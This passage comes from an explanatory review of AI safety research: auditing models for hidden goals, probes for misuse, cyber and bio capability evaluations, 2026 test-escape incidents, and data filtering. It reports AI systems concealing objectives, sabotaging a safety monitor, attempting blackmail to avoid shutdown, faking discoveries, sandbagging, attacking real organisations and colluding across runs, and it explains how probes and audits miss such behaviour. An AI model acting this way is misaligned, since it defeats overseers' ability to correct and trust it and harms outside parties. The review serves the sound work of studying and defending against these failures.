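Each d is a feature, and each a is the feature's strength in this activation. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate sums and for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features for "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These names are human interpretations, so a feature named for guilt does not prove that the model feels guilt. To find which features matter to a particular answer, Anthropic estimates how much the answer would change if each one were slightly stronger or weaker.

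### A model with a secret objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a goal that a model had learned to conceal. They taught the model that the systems scoring answers during training have certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to exploit these biases and to hide this objective from users. Teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The experiment compared black-box access, which covers only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box access, which includes its internal activity.

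*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One technique from the experiment needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This may reveal things the model learned to hide only when speaking as the assistant.

Four teams are too few to show which tools matter most, and no team can repeat the investigation once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could run it many times, as it describes in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training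 data were key to these successes. In one attempt, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by talking to the model. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same model, however, so they may do worse on others.

A newer method finds traces of the objective in answers that have nothing to do with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They measured how small changes to an activation alter what the model writes at that point and later, then averaged the effect over a thousand texts. They call this average the Jacobian lens, and it converts any activation into a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say.

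When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model from the 2025 experiment, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words as the model began to answer, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method, which decodes activations without correcting for differences between layers, found neither word in the misaligned model. But the researchers knew which words to count, while a real auditor would have to notice them in a list of mostly unremarkable words such as "chat" and "assistant".

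### Automated audits

To compare auditing tools on more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

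With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool used a helper model to write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58 percent without looking inside the model. Five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

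Part of the problem was that the agent used good evidence poorly. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Its sparse features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Sparse features related to AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Two of the black-box tools did better, with 15 successes each.

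*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also reports that current interpretability tools give auditing agents no clear advantage. Some newer tools may give them one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in ordinary prose and another to reconstruct the activations from the descriptions. Agents that could read these descriptions outperformed other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to that model's training data. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, auditors still need to check even fluent descriptions against other evidence.

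Auditors can do without internal evidence if a model doesn't try to hide its misbehavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who read a selection of them correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's own scores and summary exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but this evidence was lost when it averaged thousands of results. In one conversation, a saboteur that was supposedly repairing a safety monitor deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception.

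### Faults that appear only in certain contexts

A model can also pass behavioural tests without hiding anything if the tests never create the conditions in which it misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) studies this using an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Mixing good examples in with the bad ones seems to prevent this, because the resulting models answer standard test questions well.

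Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, less than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3 percent. In another experiment, the bad training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

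Further training on good behaviour reduced the problem but did not remove it. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a model first trained only on insecure code still gave misaligned answers to 0.41 percent of questions in the Python format, about ten times its rate on the standard questions. These experiments were small and artificial, but training data for real models also contains some bad examples among many good ones.

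Asking more questions doesn't solve this unless they include the kind that triggers the misbehavior. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 22 percent of prompts in one unusual format, and one in 10,000 of the auditor's prompts uses that format. An audit of 2,100 prompts then has only about a 5 percent chance of producing even one misaligned answer.

Internal evidence can reveal a fault on a wider range of prompts than behavior alone. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Later safety training had made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as a coding agent. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and made its replies begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top of its list. An auditor using the lens could therefore have found signs of the fault without catching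 the model cheating. But the lens found no such signs on prompts unrelated to code, so the auditor would still have needed to try coding prompts.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Companies have begun to use such evidence in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. It can help distinguish a mistake from misalignment. In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while taking them, so Anthropic could not attribute them all to misunderstanding.

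The Jacobian lens gave similar evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. In one audit, the model failed to find a flaw in some software, decided to insert one, and planned to present it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the lens output as the model changed its plan, followed by "fake" as it wrote that it would add the flaw. The model's own text did not mention deception at that stage.

When an interpretability tool lists a word, that doesn't prove the concept influenced the model's behaviour, so researchers also alter the model's internal representations and observe what it does. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When they suppressed its internal representations of words such as "fictional" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180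 runs. Its recognition of the test therefore explains some of its good behaviour, although it still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs.

Published figures often leave out this second step. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools read audit conversations, and an AI judge scored how far the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. The judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of conversations, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) objects that the system card barely indicates how the model's behaviour would change without that awareness. Anthropic can investigate this, since it suppressed such awareness in audits reported in the Opus 4.6 system card.

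### Cheap detectors of dangerous requests

Probes can monitor customers' requests for misuse at a tiny fraction of the cost of having a second language model read them all. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

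A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. The attack alone averages 10, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages almost exactly −1. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch the attack but raise too many false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59 percent chance of triggering the probe.

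The researchers' preferred design takes weighted averages over groups of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest. Using the highest average prevents a long prompt from diluting the attack, and averaging makes a single stray token less likely to cause an alarm.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
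|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 1.88% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. If the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. It also makes slightly fewer weighted errors, though that difference is within the margin of error. Google has used these findings to put probes into the public version of Gemini, and Anthropic's latest classifiers against weapons requests also begin with a cheap check of the model's internal activity.

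The figures come from test prompts rather than live traffic, and they show that such detectors are still far from secure. The preferred probe missed more than two in five attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 6.7 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions, which could obstruct people trying to defend their systems. Flash flagged 14.1 percent of those questions.

Probes could also help check whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin, or gives wrong answers, may still contain the correct information. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish true from false statements about the subject, then test it on facts that were not in its training data. Success would suggest that some of the knowledge remains, although the probe might instead be picking up clues in the wording. If the probe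 failed, that would be weaker evidence of removal, because the model might store the knowledge in a form the probe can't read.

### What a clean audit is worth

Any search for hidden goals can miss them, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a model has none. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent estimate that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm. On the easiest group of models in AuditBench, the auditing agent succeeded 51 percent of the time on average across all the tools. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 5 percent. On the hardest group, the average was 22 percent, and finding nothing would lower it only to about 8 percent.

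Real models could be even harder to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of their models one narrow behaviour, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually over long training. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised habit might operate without appearing among the concepts a model can put into words. Their lens also reads only single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several to express.

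Audits also produce false alarms. In AuditBench, altering models' internal activity to make them more honest led some to report faults they did not have, and the auditing agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent. In the sabotage experiment, the auditor found worrying behaviour in the two harmless models too, but not enough to conclude that either was probably a saboteur.

It is unclear whether these methods will keep up with more capable models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told American regulators in October 2026 that such models had become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing misaligned objectives. That warning was about oversight in general and doesn't show that interpretability is falling behind. More capable models can also make better auditors, and Sheshadri and colleagues used Haiku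 4.5, which was a small model even at the time. But their results give some reason for concern, because the interpretability tools did worst on the models most strongly trained to conceal.

### Shared tools, different searches

Interpretability research on misuse and on misalignment starts from the same activations and can use the same probes, sparse features and software to read them. A single tool can sometimes serve both purposes directly. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "injection", so it could help detect outsiders' attempts to manipulate an agent as well as the agent's own deceptions.

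A company that wants to stop cyberattacks can collect thousands of examples and train a probe on them, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has no examples and may not know what the goal is. A probe for cyberattack requests would reveal nothing about a model's secret loyalty to a government. Models that researchers have deliberately misaligned can supply some of the missing examples, and probes trained on them might reduce the cost of monitoring a company's own agents. However, a probe trained on deliberate misalignment may not detect misalignment that arises naturally. Developers would also need to keep the probe out of the model's training, as with any monitor.

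Probes that screen requests lose their value once a company publishes a model's weights, but an audit completed before then can still stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. Someone else could later retrain the model and introduce faults that were not present during the audit.

General improvements in reading activations, such as probes that keep working on unfamiliar inputs, best meet the test for research that serves both risks. Companies have a commercial reason to develop cheap detectors of dangerous requests. They have less reason to pay outsiders to hide faults in models and see whether the companies' own auditors find them, so a charitable funder would probably achieve more by funding that work.

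## Dangerous-capability evaluations

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities measure how much harm a model could do, either at someone's direction or on its own initiative, whereas auditors look for hidden goals and bad habits. Evaluators usually give the model a task that resembles part of a cyberattack or a weapons project and see how far it gets. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked three kinds of evaluation among the five most promising research areas.

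The same evaluation can help a developer assess both misuse and misalignment risk. If a model can break into well-protected networks without help, it could do so at a criminal's direction or, if misaligned, on its own initiative. A developer that learns of this ability has reason to strengthen its defences against both misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model itself.

### From a threat to a decision

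Evaluators begin with a threat, such as an attack on the computers that run a power grid, and choose tasks that require the same abilities. They try to get the model's best performance by giving it good tools and plenty of computing time and switching off its safeguards. The model's developer then compares the results with a threshold it set in advance and decides whether to release, restrict or delay the model.

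OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two such thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

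OpenAI requires the safeguards for a Critical model to stop malicious users and to contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission. The second requirement is a good reason to start using the safeguards during development. Customers can't misuse an unreleased model, but it could still attack someone from inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

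Success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a model that completes a task can certainly do at least that much. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had too little time, poor tools or a reason to hide what it can do. Outside evaluators often have limited access and short deadlines, which makes them more likely to miss a capability. A company that releases a model because it failed the tests is therefore relying on the weaker evidence.

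### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

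UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The samples are small. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine successes in twenty attempts about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. The improvement is therefore probably real, and it came without a new product name, so a test of one version may be weak evidence about the version a company eventually sells.

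Results also depend on how much computing power the evaluator lets a model use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker who uses more computing power than the evaluator could get further than the published result suggests.

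UK AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. To keep results comparable over the years, UK AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understates what recent models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate this length. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests are too easy to show whether the next model is more dangerous.

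The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because the model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. UK AISI is now building simulations with active defences.

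### Rating GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, the first for any of its models.

Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen test material in training. The company built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it developed working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

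OpenAI worked with the security company Irregular on a further check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so predictions of what an AI system will find difficult appear unreliable. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

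That conclusion seems to conflict with a rating based on attacks against hardened targets. However, the two companies tested different systems and may mean different things by "hardened", and other words in OpenAI's definition, such as "many", are also open to judgement. The stricter reading seems right when the evidence is divided, because too low a rating could have led OpenAI to release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, while too high a rating only slows its work and inconveniences some customers.

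### Novices in a laboratory

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by letting it hack, but making a biological weapon takes physical work. A model's high score on written biology questions doesn't show how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this help in 153 people with little laboratory experience.

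The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three central tasks, which was the study's main outcome. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated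 that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

Benchmark scores would have suggested a larger benefit. The models often gave wrong details on one of the central tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better on the cell culture task.

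However, the trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is stronger evidence against a very large average benefit from mid-2025 models, but models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

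An average benefit also leaves out how many people try. If AI raised each person's chance of success by 40 percent and doubled the number of attempts, there would be 2.8 times as many successes. A trial with a fixed number of participants can measure only the first effect, and a trial of novices can't show what experts gain. UK AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals would give less protection.

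### What a model does unprompted

To assess misuse risk, evaluators need to know how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A misaligned model can be dangerous even if it is no more useful to people than a search engine, as long as it has enough ability to do harm and a tendency to use that ability. Evaluators therefore also have to test what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

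The laboratory trial is somewhat relevant to misalignment because it measured how well models could guide beginners, and an AI system that tried to obtain a pathogen would need people to do the physical work. Hacking tests are more directly relevant because a model can break into a network without human help.

OpenAI built a test of unprompted behaviour from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. In each simulation, the model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

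The two models ranked in the opposite order in UK AISI's simulations of unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. Some of this gap may reflect ability rather than inclination, because UK AISI's figures are for completed attacks, which a model that is better at hacking will complete more often, while OpenAI counted attempts. OpenAI also had strong reason to correct the specific behaviour that had embarrassed it in July, and a model can learn not to take one kind of shortcut and still take another.

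Anthropic similarly acknowledges that audits of its own models before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the incidents it later discovered. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The new test is useful, but Anthropic wrote it only after seeing the failure and expects that other gaps remain.

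### Recognising tests and hiding ability

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. In one OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model recognised tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The clues that reveal a test are hard to hide. UK AISI took countermeasures before it placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform, but the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

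How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour then changes. If a model would misbehave 10 percent of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test, an evaluator would observe misbehaviour 9.8 percent of the time at a recognition rate of 2 percent. At a recognition rate of 20.6 percent, the evaluator would observe it 7.9 percent of the time, which is still a clear warning, but at 95 percent, only 0.5 percent of the time. The rise in OpenAI's training run is therefore more worrying as a trend than for its immediate effect, unless the model recognises the most revealing tests more often than the rest. A count based on the model's written reasoning could also underestimate how often it recognises tests.

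Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* attributed the incidents more to operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation. Its researchers returned Mythos 5 to earlier points in the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now believes that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

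This makes simulated results hard to interpret in either direction. In Anthropic's new test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly describing the environment as simulated, so their 30 percent rate may overstate the danger in real use. But Mythos 5 had also described its environment as simulated when it was not.

Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can, threatens tests of every kind. If a model sandbags on a hacking test, its developer could end up with weak safeguards against both criminals and the model itself. Astra's tests showed that it can sandbag undetected when told to, but not that it would do so unprompted. UK AISI has run an auditing game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Reliable detection would make many other evaluations more trustworthy.

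### Harm done by the tests

Evaluators who switch off a model's safeguards depend on the test environment to contain it, and in 2026 several environments failed to do so. Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed a company database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, 15 real systems ran malicious software that Mythos 5 had published. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

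A later search of about 481 million records confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. All four took place in exercises built by one outside partner, which Anthropic had identified in July as Irregular.

Other companies had similar failures. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a configuration error led to Meta's incident, and Fortune (2026) adds that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. Willison (2026) quotes a press report of three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google has confirmed the break-ins. When several developers rely on the same evaluator, a mistake there can affect all of them. Developers keep hiring Irregular because few organisations can test models at this level, as its work on Astra shows.

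UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers the July test in which agents had permission to use the internet. UK AISI made 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. UK AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. Agents also worked together across supposedly independent runs, with later agents using accounts an earlier one had left behind.

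Some agents had incorrect instructions that made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Others had what they needed and still went beyond the exercise. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and only its general security monitoring detected it. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

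Tighter containment can make a test understate the danger, because a model cut off from the internet may do worse than a real attacker would with the same model. Even so, the case for containment has grown stronger. These incidents were minor compared with the disasters that evaluators hope to prevent, but evaluators test models before anyone knows what they can do, so testing a far more capable model could itself cause a catastrophe.

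### When results change decisions

A measurement of danger reduces risk mostly through what people do about it. For a dangerous ability, the share of the risk that an evaluation removes is roughly

chance of detecting it × chance that the company acts × share of the risk that the action removes

If these are 80, 50 and 75 percent, the evaluation removes 30 percent of the risk. It removes none if the company never acts. An evaluation can also increase risk if it misses the danger and the company then relaxes its safeguards.

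Some benefits of these evaluations don't depend on the developer's restraint. OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers, who can then repair them. UK AISI's results support official advice to businesses on protecting their networks. But neither the repairs nor the advice would do much about a pathogen or a model seeking power, so the main question is whether companies act on bad results.

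In Astra's case, OpenAI did delay parts of the model's development, and it at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It went further with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a clear case of a misalignment test changing a commercial decision.

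Anthropic had weakened its commitment to such decisions in February. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on. But the condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

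OpenAI withheld one product after seeing its test results, whereas Anthropic changed a general promise about what it would do in future. Anthropic still halted some training and testing in the summer, and OpenAI's decision doesn't oblige it to withhold the next model. The two cases suggest that companies sometimes act on bad results, but that outsiders can't rely on them to do so.

Withholding a model also protects against misuse more than misalignment. Customers can't use GPT-6.1 Astra for an attack without access to it, but OpenAI's staff could still run it, and the incidents of 2026 all happened before release or in special test conditions. The protection against misuse is also temporary, because open models catch up within months.

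Cyber evaluations are good candidates for the test for research that serves both risks, because the same result can justify protection against customers and against the model. Suppose a programme of them would achieve 70 percent as much against mass death as the best specialised project, and 60 percent as much against extinction, if companies acted on every bad result. The fractions add up to 1.3, but both shrink when companies ignore results, so the total stays above the required 1 only if companies act more than about 77 percent of the time. Trials with novices in laboratories would probably fail the test because they bear mainly on mass death from misuse, although a funder who counts deaths might still fund them as specialised research. Whether cyber evaluations are worth funding could depend as much on a law requiring companies to act on bad results as on the quality of the evaluations.

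## Removing dangerous knowledge from models

If an evaluation shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer can restrict who uses it or build a model that doesn't know how to make the weapon. An attacker who got past that model's refusals would gain little, and the model would have fewer ways to do harm if it turned out to be misaligned. The protection depends on how thoroughly developers can remove the knowledge and how easily an attacker or the model itself can recover it.

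### Filtering, unlearning and removable modules

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the collection before training begins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual safeguard for AI models of biology. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

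In unlearning, developers train a finished model further so that hazardous text no longer produces useful internal activity, while the model's activity on harmless text stays much the same. One such method, circuit breaking, pushes the activity on hazardous text away from its original pattern. But much of the knowledge seems to remain in the network, and an attacker can often recover it by fine-tuning the model (training it a little more on chosen texts).

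Developers can also confine the knowledge to a part of the network that they can remove later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes reserving some of the model's parameters for hazardous knowledge. During training, hazardous examples change only those parameters. The model processes harmless examples with the reserved parameters set to zero, so it learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

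In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put each kind of dangerous knowledge in its own removable module. Their experiments, on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, suggest that one such model can replace several trained separately on differently filtered data. A company could then switch on a virology module only for vetted scientists. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any product.

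### When the weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies, and UK AISI considers most safeguards largely infeasible. Removing dangerous knowledge before release is one of the few protections left, so researchers judge removal methods largely by how much retraining an attacker needs to restore the knowledge.

Kyle O'Brien (not the O'Brien of the expert survey), Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in the final phase. In a less strict version, a small classifier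 checked the flagged documents in the final phase and cleared nearly half of them for training.

The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Models can guess many of these answers, and always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for chance. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder test. They also scored lower than an unfiltered model on multiple choice, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

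Filtering withstood attacks much better than circuit breaking. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biological text, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

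This resistance is less impressive when measured in money. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $100 if each chip costs $3 an hour. The researchers accept that an attacker who can do this much training can easily do more, and think the main obstacle may be finding good text to train on. The collection they used, with its accompanying tests, cost its makers over $200,000, but once one person compiles and shares such a collection, other attackers can use it.

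The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When given a relevant scientific abstract, they answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

### Finer filters and a much larger model

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a third of the way to chance, with no significant loss elsewhere. The classifier that did best on artificial examples was a poor second-stage filter for real training data, so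 choosing what to remove is harder than scores on artificial examples suggest.

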